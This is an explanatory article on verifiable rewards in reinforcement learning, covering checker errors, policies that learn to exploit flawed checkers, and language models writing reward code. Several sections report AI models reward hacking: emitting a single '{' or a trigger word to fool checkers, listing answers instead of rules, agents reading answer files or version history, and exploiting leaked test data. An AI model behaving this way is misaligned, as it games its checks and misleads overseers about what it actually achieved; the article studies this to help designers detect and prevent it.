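If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an *advantage* $A_i$ of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so.

If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance (0.99⁸) of failing all eight attempts. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, that chance rises to 99%.

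### Two kinds of error

A checker can refuse a correct attempt or reward a wrong one, and both errors have ordinary causes:

| Check | Correct attempt that it refuses | Wrong attempt that it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Distance threshold | Cube on the target, but the camera misjudges its position | Cube resting on the robot's forearm near the target |
| Answer match | "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2" | Right number from faulty reasoning |
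| Unit tests | Working fix that gives a function a different name | Program that fails on inputs no test covers |

Gupta and Joshi point out that whether it is an error to accept a correct number reached through faulty reasoning depends on what the designer wanted. If the goal is only a correct final answer, the checker worked correctly.

When answer-matching programs err, they mostly reject correct answers. In an audit by Xin that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the stored answer but written differently. Xin also found that one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more.

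Unit tests can also fail correct code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and a model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six software engineers, which found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they tested for functions that the problem description didn't ask for. One suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model that fixes the bug without creating a function of that name fails.

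OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. But the 82 flawed problems make up at least 16% of the 500. That is well above the 5–10% error rate given in *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI.

Some models can also pass such strict tests by remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one task, the model drew on its memory of the project's release notes to identify a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. As a training reward, such a test would favour memory of the project's history over skill at fixing bugs.

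The benchmark also has false positives. Gupta and Joshi report that Rajan's automated search for loopholes found incorrect fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Replacement tests written by language models did not reliably solve the problem, because 61.9% of them were defective and rejected even the reference fix.

### What random errors do to the signal

The simplest model of how much such errors affect training assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Let $r^*$ be the reward from a perfect checker, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward from the real checker. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that the real checker rewards a wrong answer, and $\rho^-$ the probability that it gives no reward to a correct one.

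A wrong answer then has an expected reward of $\rho^+$, and a correct answer has an expected reward of $1-\rho^-$. One formula covers both:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

Setting $r^*$ to 0 or 1 gives back the two cases. Averaged over a group of answers, the expected reward is $\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,\bar r^*$, where $\bar r^*$ is the fraction of the group that is correct. The algorithm subtracts the group average from each reward, so the $\rho^+$ at the front cancels:

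$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_i - \text{mean}(\tilde r)] = J\,(r_i^* - \bar r^*), \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Apart from the factor $J$, this is what a perfect checker would give. Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index.

Suppose a checker rewards 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, so $J = 1 - 0.05 - 0.20 = 0.75$. If two of eight answers are correct, the expected average reward in the group is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.2375. A correct answer's expected reward is 0.80, which is 0.5625 above the average, and a wrong answer's is 0.05, which is 0.1875 below it. With a perfect checker, these differences would be 0.75 and 0.25. The checker's errors shrink both differences to three quarters of their size without changing their signs.

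The algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the effect. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, include this step and derive how the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes during training:

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive while $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, so the share of wrong answers falls toward 0 when $J$ is positive, rises toward 1 when $J$ is negative, and doesn't change systematically when $J$ is zero. If the model never answers correctly, $p = 1$ and the right-hand side is zero, so the model never learns the problem. However, the equation treats each problem separately, and practice on easier problems can presumably raise the chance of a first success on harder ones.

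The division also makes checker errors more harmful on hard problems. With the same checker and a model that is right 25% of the time, the advantage gap between correct and wrong answers is about 76% of its error-free size. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the gap is about 32% of its error-free size, and 86% of the rewarded answers are wrong. Training still moves in the right direction, because a correct answer is sixteen times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one.

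Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small language model on Python tasks and flipping some of the rewards at random. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. In their theory, random errors slow learning without changing the final result, but real training runs stop before reaching that point. Gupta and Joshi report that runs with $J = 0.3$ ended with 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

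Some models learn well even when many rewards are wrong. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard mathematics test although the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. Without reversals, it reached 75.9%. Yet Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where $J$ is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. The formula therefore omits something about the model that affects learning even when nobody is exploiting the checker.

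### Errors that the policy can find

A larger problem is the assumption that $\rho^+$ stays constant. $\rho^+$ is an average over the wrong answers the policy currently gives, and training changes those answers.

Suppose one wrong answer in twenty contains a certain word, and the checker accepts every answer with that word. At the start, $\rho^+$ is still 0.05 and $J$ is still 0.75. But a wrong answer with the word now earns 1 every time, while a correct answer without it earns 0.80 on average. In the group above, these rewards are 0.76 and 0.56 above the average, so training reinforces the word more strongly than it reinforces correct mathematics. Once every wrong answer contains the word, $\rho^+$ is 1 and $J$ is −0.20. With no false negatives, both kinds of answer would earn the same, but the word is usually easier to produce than a correct solution.

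Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors of this sort in a checker for sums of decimal numbers. With an accurate checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the checker accepted anything containing "Certainly", the model put that word at the start of its answers, went on doing mostly correct arithmetic, and levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The damage depended on the behaviour that came with the word. (Using an exact checker on every second step prevented collapse.)

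Numerical tolerances also caused problems. When the checker accepted answers within a fixed relative error, the model learned to give approximate answers, and by about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly all of its wrong ones. Egashira and colleagues then removed half of the accepted range, so that the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value. This checker made fewer errors on any given set of answers, but training with it went worse, probably because it pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates. A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will harm training.

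False negatives did much less damage. One checker rejected every answer in English, which initially meant almost all correct answers. A Qwen model trained with it switched to Chinese and still learned arithmetic, because it earned the reward only when its answer was also correct.

### Rule-based and model-based checkers for mathematics

In practice, choosing a mathematics checker means choosing between these two errors. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared checkers built from fixed rules with language models that read an answer and decide whether it matches the known one. Deciding whether answers match is a narrower job than scoring an essay against a rubric. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four training sets and used GPT-4o to label them, after confirming on a sample that its labels agreed closely with people's.

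When the three rule-based checkers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve more of the complicated problems whose answers can be written in many ways, so a rule-based checker can reject more correct answers as training improves the model.

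Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with several reward systems. The combined systems applied the rules first, then used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to recheck any answer that failed them.

| Reward during training | Average on six mathematics benchmarks | Signs of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0 | No |
| Rules, then an untrained checking model | 57.3 | No |
| Rules, then the same model trained to check answers | 55.6 | Yes |

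These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so small differences may not mean much. The third row is still odd, because training had made the checking model better on the labelled answers. Among the labelled answers that the rules had rejected, the trained model accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

After about 450 training iterations, the reward from this checker rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single character such as "{", or long meaningless text, and the checker accepted both. The labelled answers were models' attempts to solve the problems, so the checker's good performance on them was little evidence of how it would judge answers like these.

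Huang and colleagues later tested many checking models on 13 kinds of fake answer. The untrained model from the second row accepted 24% of the "empty symbol" answers, close to the 30% its trained version accepted. It may have avoided being exploited only because the policy never found this weakness, as Huang and colleagues also guess. A checker called xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of fake answer. When they used it to train a policy, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

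This result makes the rule-based checkers look better. They reject 14% of correct answers, which loses some of the training signal, but training with them never led the policy to write "{".

### Leaky test suites

Unit tests have the opposite weakness, since a wrong program passes if no test catches it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how this affects training in an experiment whose main hypotheses and analysis were fixed in advance. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per exercise. Before training, about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set.

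Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises for 400 steps, with five runs rewarded by the original tests and five by the extra tests. Everything else was the same. Zhang used the extra tests to score both groups on exercises that neither had trained on.

The runs with the leaky tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but scored only 0.20 points lower on the new exercises. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set beforehand as the largest acceptable loss. Most of the extra reward was therefore measurement error that had little effect on what the models could do.

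The leak was real, though. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and found that 47.6% were genuinely wrong. Most of the others had run into faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or similar problems. (Counting every disagreement between two test suites as a false positive would have roughly doubled the figure.)

The policy did not learn to exploit these errors as it had exploited "python" and "{". The share of false positives among rewarded programs was about 15% at both the beginning and the end of training, and it did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps with two other models. Most of the characteristic wrong outputs already appeared when Zhang sampled from the untrained models. The errors probably didn't spread because each gap in the tests belonged to one exercise. A program that wrongly passes three tests on one exercise doesn't help with the next, whereas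 a single character that fools the checker works on every problem. Correct programs also earned the same reward as the false positives, so in most groups nothing favoured the wrong ones.

This is reassuring only for small models on short exercises. A stronger model might find a trick that works across many test suites, such as detecting that a test is running. The experiment also showed that an engineer can find tests that let wrong programs pass with little compute. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. The results closely predicted which exercises would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) goes further and attacks the checker with automatically varied inputs before training starts.

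### Lists in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models logic puzzles that described eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applied the rule to the listed trains and compared the results with the correct directions. A model could therefore pass any of the puzzles by listing the answers ("train0 is eastbound, train3 is eastbound") instead of giving a rule.

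To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and ran the same answer again. A list of names then fails, while a real rule still works because the red cars are still red.

On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 used such a shortcut once, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting 59 times, and GPT-5 nano 184 times. GPT-5 mini used none at its lowest setting, so more thinking time gave it more opportunity to find the flaw. No model that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without verifiable rewards used a shortcut, but they had to infer how the commercial models were trained. Two OLMo 3 models that did train on verifiable rewards also used none. OLMo 3.1, a successor with more of this training, used 13 shortcuts across all 1,000 puzzles.

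Their training experiment is stronger evidence, because they trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model and changed only the checker. With the original checker, the reward and the score on the renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept rising while the score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

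Both checkers are fixed programs with no weights to tune, and neither specifies how to find a rule. The better one tests for a property that every real rule has and a list of names lacks. To think of that property, the designer has to know how a model might cheat, and designers of hard-coded checks often learn this only after a model has cheated.

### Agents that can reach the answer

When a language model works as an *agent*, running commands and opening files by itself, it can often get the right result without solving the task. A program that checks only the result gives a copied answer the same reward as one the model worked out, however accurately the program compares answers.

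*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents take such opportunities. In one task, the agent must work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata reveals a file containing the coordinates. Trying to read or use the file counts as cheating, but merely noticing the clue does not. Of the nine agents tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average cheating rate across ten task categories, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%.

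The software category is closest to the unit tests above. The agent has to fix a bug, and the project's version history contains the fix that a person wrote. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never looked for it, but Kimi K3 did on 53% of the tasks. GPT-6 Sol still cheated on every task in several other categories, so its good behaviour around code did not carry over. Because Phan and colleagues tested finished agents, their results can't show how much of this behaviour came from training on success checks.

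A numerical score can be just as easy to inflate. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents to build prediction models and improve their score on a public test set. Each dataset contained an optional shortcut that raised the public score but not the score on a hidden test set. In one dataset, the training and public test data included rows from the same sources, so an agent could look up a source's typical value instead of predicting it. Judge models classified 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking, and 82.5% of the runs on that dataset.

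Telling the agents not to rely on such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. On the two tasks that involved predicting a number, every run that the judges classed as hacking scored worse on the hidden set than on the public one, usually by a wide margin. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this does not independently confirm their verdicts. But an engineer who keeps some test data hidden from the agent can make the same comparison without a judge.

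## How a language model writes and revises reward code

A language model can write and revise reward functions in the trial-and-error loop that designers otherwise go through by hand. It usually writes the kind of weighted sum a person would, but it can try many more versions. The experts who designed rewards for Booth and colleagues tried about four each, while Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built around GPT-4 in 2023, trains policies on up to 400 reward functions for a single task. Most later systems keep Eureka's loop and replace one part of it.

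### What the model receives and returns

Eureka's prompt starts with a short description of the task, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible. The prompt then includes source code from the simulator, which contains the variables the model can use, such as the positions of the fingertips. A script extracts only the code that computes the robot's observations, to save money and fit within the model's limited context. If the environment came with a reward, the script leaves it out, so the model has to design one from scratch.

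The prompt also contains general advice to use only variables that exist, keep each term in a sensible range with a function such as an exponential, and return every component alongside the total.

Text2Reward (2023) gives the model a hand-written Python summary of the environment instead of its source code. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) renamed the variables and left out the simulator's name so that GPT-4 could not simply recall a published reward.

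The model replies with a Python function. One of Eureka's tasks is ShadowHand, in which a simulated hand turns an object to a target orientation. In a published run, the best reward of the first round had a single term, `exp(-20 * rot_diff)`, where `rot_diff` measures how far the object is from its target orientation.

### Screening, training and selection

Eureka samples 16 candidates per round from the same prompt. Some crash, but if each independently had a 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about once in 65,000 rounds. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. Several later systems send the error message back to the model so it can fix the code.

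Training takes the most compute, so some systems also try to reject bad rewards before training begins. CARD (2025) keeps attempts from earlier rounds and checks that a new reward scores the successful ones above the failures. It is unclear how much training this kind of screening avoids when the language model is good. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested a check that each reward scores an expert demonstration above random behaviour, and the check rejected none of about 600 candidates.

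Eureka then trains one policy on each working candidate, scores the policies with the task metric and keeps the reward whose policy did best. The next round consists of 16 revisions of that reward. Each search has five rounds of 16 candidates. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task, in case one got stuck on a mediocre reward, for a total of 400 candidates.

Each candidate reward gets only one training run, and scores vary between runs. Picking the highest of 80 scores favours lucky runs, so the winner's score during the search is probably too high. Training five new policies on the final reward corrects for this. But the search still tunes the reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, as human designers also tend to do.

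### Feedback on each component

Before each revision, the model receives the winning code and a record of how training went. The record lists the value of every reward component at about ten points during training, along with the task metric and the length of the episodes. The prompt suggests how to read these numbers:

- If the success rate stays near zero, rewrite the whole reward.
- If a component barely changes, training cannot optimise it as written, so rescale, rewrite or drop it.
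- If a component is much larger than the others, scale it down.

Eureka keeps only the latest reward and its feedback in the prompt, so the model cannot look back at older attempts.

Component values can reveal an imbalance between reward terms that the task metric doesn't show. In one published example, the reward for a running humanoid was $e^{v} + e^{h}$, where $v$ is forward speed and $h$ is torso height. During training, the speed term grew from about 1 to more than 200, while the height term stayed between 3.0 and 3.3. The task metric alone would have shown only how fast the humanoid ran. GPT-4 changed the terms to $e^{v/5}$ and $e^{h/10}$ and added a penalty for forceful actions. At a speed of 5, the speed term fell from 148 to 2.7, much closer to the new height term of about 1.1. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

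To measure the value of this feedback, Ma and colleagues removed the component values and left only the task metric. The average normalised score on the nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. (The normalised score is 0 for training on the task metric itself and 1 for the benchmark's human-written reward.)

Revision also worked better than generating more first attempts. Two rounds of 16 candidates produced better rewards than 32 first attempts on both the Isaac tasks and a set of 20 two-handed tasks.

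### What the edits look like

Ma and colleagues illustrate three types of edit with a reward for turning an object in the hand:

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Change a constant | exp(−20 × rot_diff) | exp(−30 × rot_diff) |
| Change a functional form | distance | exp(−10 × distance) |
| Add a term | none | −0.2 × angular-velocity penalty |

The new constant concentrates the reward near the target. When `rot_diff` is 0.1, the term is now 0.05 instead of 0.14, while a perfect match still gives 1.

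Changing the functional form also fixes a mistake. The old reward added "distance", the gap between the object and the nearest fingertip, instead of subtracting it, so the reward was higher when the hand stayed away from the object. The exponential version increases as the hand gets closer.

The added term contains a new mistake. It is meant to penalise fast spinning, but the code computes it like this:

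```
penalty = exp(-5 * (speed - 0.5)) if speed > 0.5 else 0
```

The penalty is about 1 just above the threshold but 0.007 at a speed of 1.5, so the reward penalises moderate speeds much more than high ones.

The same mistake appears in the published ShadowHand run, with a threshold of 5. GPT-4's output described the term as a penalty on large angular velocities, and the task score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 consecutive successes. The improvement may be luck, or the term may have helped for some other reason. Eureka selects a reward by the score of its policy and never checks whether a term does what its name suggests. A person could find this error by reading the code, but the loop does not require anyone to read it.

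### Systems that change one part of the loop

*Language to Rewards*, which Yu and colleagues published a few months before Eureka, gives the model less freedom. In response to one prompt, the model turns the instruction into a structured description of the motion. In response to another, it turns that description into calls to reward terms that an engineer wrote beforehand. A planner optimises the resulting reward without training a policy. A person can also type corrections.

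Templates prevent many coding errors, but they limit what a reward can express. Ma and colleagues built a version for their two-handed tasks in which the model could mainly reward objects being close together, far apart or similarly oriented. For pouring water from a kettle into a bucket, the model wrote a reward for keeping the kettle's spout and handle close to the bucket's handle and each hand close to its object. The policy trained with this reward succeeded 7% of the time.

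**Human comments.** Text2Reward lets the model write free-form code. In its interactive version, a person watches a video of the trained policy and describes what is wrong, and the model revises the reward. The person's comments take the place of Eureka's numbers. (Ma and colleagues also tried a version of Eureka with human feedback.)

Eureka keeps only the best candidate reward, although a discarded one may contain a useful term. REvolve keeps a population of rewards, divided into 13 groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. GPT-4 creates new rewards by changing one component of an existing reward or combining components from two. REvolve keeps a new reward if it scores at least its group's average.

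In one published example for a self-driving car, a new reward function combines the speed and distance terms from one parent with the collision penalty from the other, which raises the penalty from 1 to 100. The larger penalty matters even though the code clips the total to between −1 and 1, because a full speed reward of 1 could cancel the old penalty, whereas a collision now always gives −1.

In each generation of REvolve, ten evaluators each compared 20 pairs of short videos, and an Elo system, the kind used to rank chess players, turned their choices into a score for each policy. Evaluators also ticked boxes for what they liked or disliked, and GPT-4 received this feedback. Hazra and colleagues also built an automatic version that uses a hand-written task metric instead of human judgments. Both versions beat the corresponding version of Eureka on driving, running and opening a door, but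 the comparison used only two random seeds.

**Tree search.** Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, store every reward in a tree, where each branch is a sequence of revisions. To decide what to revise next, the search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N_{\text{child}}}} + v\right)$$

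$Q$ reflects the task scores of a reward and its descendants, and $N$ counts visits. The square root favours branches that the search has rarely tried. If the parent has 20 visits, the square root is about 2.5 for a child with one visit and 0.8 for a child with ten. The last term, $v$, comes from the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is. This estimate helps early on, when most task scores are near zero. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks over time, so the search concentrates on the best branches.

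The model can then change the structure of the chosen reward, adjust its constants, borrow from high-scoring rewards, reason about the whole branch or try something deliberately different.

**Reusable components.** *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of named reward terms instead of complete rewards. It weights each term partly by the language model's judgement and partly by how closely the term's value correlated with the task score during training. The correlation is useful but can mislead, because a term may rise as a result of better performance without causing it. If every new version of the pool does clearly worse than the best so far, the system returns to the previous pool.

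*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that searches for a reward function without the task metric. RDA uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks and score videos of the trained policy on each subtask. It selects the reward function with the highest average score and uses GPT-5's written diagnosis to guide the next revision.

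In one of their examples, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. It pushed the package successfully, but with its torso. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the box 0.5 out of 1 and noted that the reward for forward motion had overshadowed the one for contact. It then made this change:

```
bilateral_contact  = min(left_contact, right_contact)
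reward_box_forward = clip(forward_raw * bilateral_contact, 0, 1)
```

The reward multiplies forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact values, so pushing the box gives no reward if either hand is off it. If the terms were added in a weighted sum instead, enough forward motion could make up for missing contact, whatever the weights.

Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time on this task and a difficult charger-plugging task. Starting each policy from the best earlier one raised the average success rate from 0.50 to 0.55. Adding video analysis raised it to 0.83, and splitting the task into subtasks raised it to 1.0. RDA has trouble when the reward for an early subtask discourages a later one. In a basketball task, for example, the reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from learning to throw it.

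### Whether the search can use the task metric

These systems differ most in what they need from the designer. *A Bird's-Eye View* calls a method *supervised* if it uses the benchmark's score during the search and *unsupervised* if it doesn't.

| System | What it changes | How it chooses between rewards | Uses the task metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | Fixed templates | A person's corrections | No |
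| Text2Reward | Human comments | No ranking | No |
| Eureka | The basic loop | Task metric | Yes |
| REvolve | Population of rewards | Human preferences | Only in the automatic version |
| RF-Agent | Tree of revisions | Task metric | Yes |
| MLREF | Pool of components | Task metric | Yes |
| RDA | Visual feedback | Vision-language judge | No |

Hazra and colleagues argue against supervised methods on the grounds that a designer who could write a good metric for scoring rewards could write a good reward about as easily. This is too strong for tasks like lifting a cube, where a success check is easy to write but too sparse to learn from. The argument applies better to driving, where no simple check captures good behaviour. A supervised search can also make a flawed metric more harmful, because it tries many rewards and keeps the one that scores best, even if that reward teaches the policy to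 exploit the flaw.

Unsupervised methods don't need a metric, but they depend on what the judge can see. *A Bird's-Eye View* reports that RDA performed unevenly on Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks. A camera can show whether a robot pressed a button, but it may not show whether the robot properly washed a patient in bed.

### Why published comparisons disagree

Each new system tends to beat the older ones in its own paper, and the size of the improvement can depend on a single task. Gao et al. and Liu et al. both report average normalised scores on seven Isaac tasks. One of these is opening a cabinet, where the human-written reward scores 0.11 and the sparse reward scores 0.04. Normalising divides by the difference of 0.07, so a raw score of 0.79 becomes almost 11. The last column gives the averages without the cabinet task.

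| Study and model | System | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | REvolve (automatic) | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| MLREF, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

RF-Agent keeps a smaller lead in its own study, but in the MLREF study Eureka moves from last place to first. Opening a cabinet is a real skill, and MLREF did it almost perfectly. The task should therefore count, but it should not decide the ranking by itself.

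The choice of language model can matter as much as the search method. In the RF-Agent study, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o raised Eureka's average from 0.63 to 2.00, while tree search with GPT-4o-mini reached 1.70.

### Six methods on equal terms

*A Bird's-Eye View* (October 2026) tries to remove these differences. It rewrites 14 published methods as settings of one program, so methods that share a step run the same code for it. It then compares six of them on 21 tasks: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, RDA, CARD and R\*, which recombines reward terms and refits their constants. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight.

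The automatic version of REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA did best on the fourth, the humanoid tasks. The other methods had no consistent ranking. CARD used about a tenth as much training as the others and did worse, but by less than that difference would suggest.

Outside Meta-World, a group of ten tasks for a robot arm, the supervised methods ranked candidates by the benchmark's human-written reward. The model never saw that reward's code, but the ranking still relied on a person's design work, an advantage the methods would lack on a new task.

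### Thirty design choices

The benchmark also tested 30 individual design choices by turning each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD where it applied, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- Evaluate the policy from the point in training where its own reward peaked, instead of the final policy.
- Give the model a summary of the feedback.
- Score candidates by task success.
- Show the model the last four turns of the conversation.

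Neither more elaborate ideas, such as separate populations, nor feedback on each reward component clearly helped. The second result seems to conflict with the 28.6% loss in performance that Eureka reported without such feedback. But Eureka used GPT-4 and saw the largest losses on complex robots, while the 2026 tests used a much stronger model and mostly simpler bodies. The older figure may therefore be a poor guide to current models.

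Later rounds helped less, probably because most of their revisions only adjust constants. In a separate test, Eureka generated 16 candidates per task, either all at once or over several rounds. The choice made little difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks, but a single round did worst on the three harder ones, which included inserting a peg. Feedback thus seems to help mainly when the first attempts do not solve the task.

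Revision did not generally make the rewards more like the human-written reference rewards either. A reward's distance from its reference had almost no correlation with its task score (−0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo's simulated bodies), so a model-written reward can work well without resembling the one a person wrote.

ERA-U came from a search for a better combination, which started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. It makes five simple changes to RDA. The model describes its design before writing code, the judge receives numerical states as well as images, the judge gives a continuous score, the system keeps the best reward so far unless a new one beats it, and each policy is evaluated at the peak of its own reward. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward.

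ERA-S came first and ERA-U second over all 21 tasks, and the order stayed the same without the tasks used in development. Neither won everywhere, since older methods had the highest average on seven tasks. But ERA-U's result is notable because it never used the task metric during the search. (In a small set of human ratings, high scores did not reliably mean natural behaviour.)

### What a search costs

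Most of the cost comes from training policies, not from writing code. The published figures use different simulators and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of scale:

| System | Policies per search | Reported computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Up to 80 | Less than a day on eight A100 GPUs |
| REvolve, driving | 112 | About 50 hours per generation on 16 A100s |
| REvolve, running or opening a door | 112 | About 24 hours per generation on 16 A100s |
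| 2026 benchmark, humanoids | 40 | About 24 H200 GPU-hours in total |
| 2026 benchmark, care tasks | 40 | About 7.5 H200 GPU-hours in total |

REvolve's driving search takes about 5,600 GPU-hours over seven generations, so Hazra and colleagues ran only two seeds. The language model uses little compute by comparison. The roughly 1,500 searches in the 2026 benchmark averaged about 130 model calls and 1.5 million tokens each.

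## Model-written and human-written reward code in controlled tests

In 2023, Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They reported that the reward functions GPT-4 wrote outperformed those written by experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but later studies reuse much of the experiment's design.

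The experts' rewards came with the benchmarks, and the researchers who designed the tasks had written them. The normalised score for each task has this formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

Each term is the task metric that policies reach with one kind of reward, and "sparse" means training on the task metric itself. If policies reach 2 with the sparse reward, 6 with the expert's and 9 with the model's, the score is (9 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.75, which is 75% above the expert's score of 1.

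A few tasks had extreme scores, so Ma and colleagues limited each score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The average of 1.52 still doesn't mean that a typical task improved by half, because it would be the same if seven tasks scored 3 and the other 22 averaged 1.05.

The 83% probably includes ties. In their detailed results, Ma and colleagues write that Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

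### Four hundred candidates against one

For each task, Ma and colleagues compared the best of up to 400 Eureka candidates with one fixed human-written reward. Eureka also chose among its candidates using the same human-written task metric as the final comparison. Training new policies on the winning reward doesn't remove the advantage Eureka gained by searching for a high score on that metric.

On average, the best of Eureka's first 16 candidates was worse than the human reward, and Eureka overtook it only in later rounds of search. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could beat a published reward when it had a task metric and a lot of computing power, but not that its first attempt was better than an expert's.

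One bias instead favored the human-written rewards, because the learning algorithm's settings came from the benchmarks, whose designers had tuned them to work well with those rewards. Booth and colleagues found that a reward's rank under one setting poorly predicts its rank under another, so this bias could have been large. However, the search could partly adapt by keeping whatever worked under those settings. Nobody has measured which of these biases was larger.

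Ma and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 had just rewritten the human rewards. They measured the correlation between the two rewards on steps collected from training runs on the Isaac tasks. Most of the model's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few correlated negatively but still trained better policies. The correlation was lower on harder tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards for those tasks are further from optimal, which leaves more room for a different reward to be better. That is plausible, but the correlation can also be low when two rewards are differently shaped functions of the same distance.

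In a smaller experiment, Eureka was given the human reward as its first candidate. On every task tested, the result was better than both the human reward and what Eureka usually produced. The Eureka paper concludes that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. This fits the think-aloud study by Booth and colleagues, in which experts knew what they wanted but chose numbers that led to a different policy.

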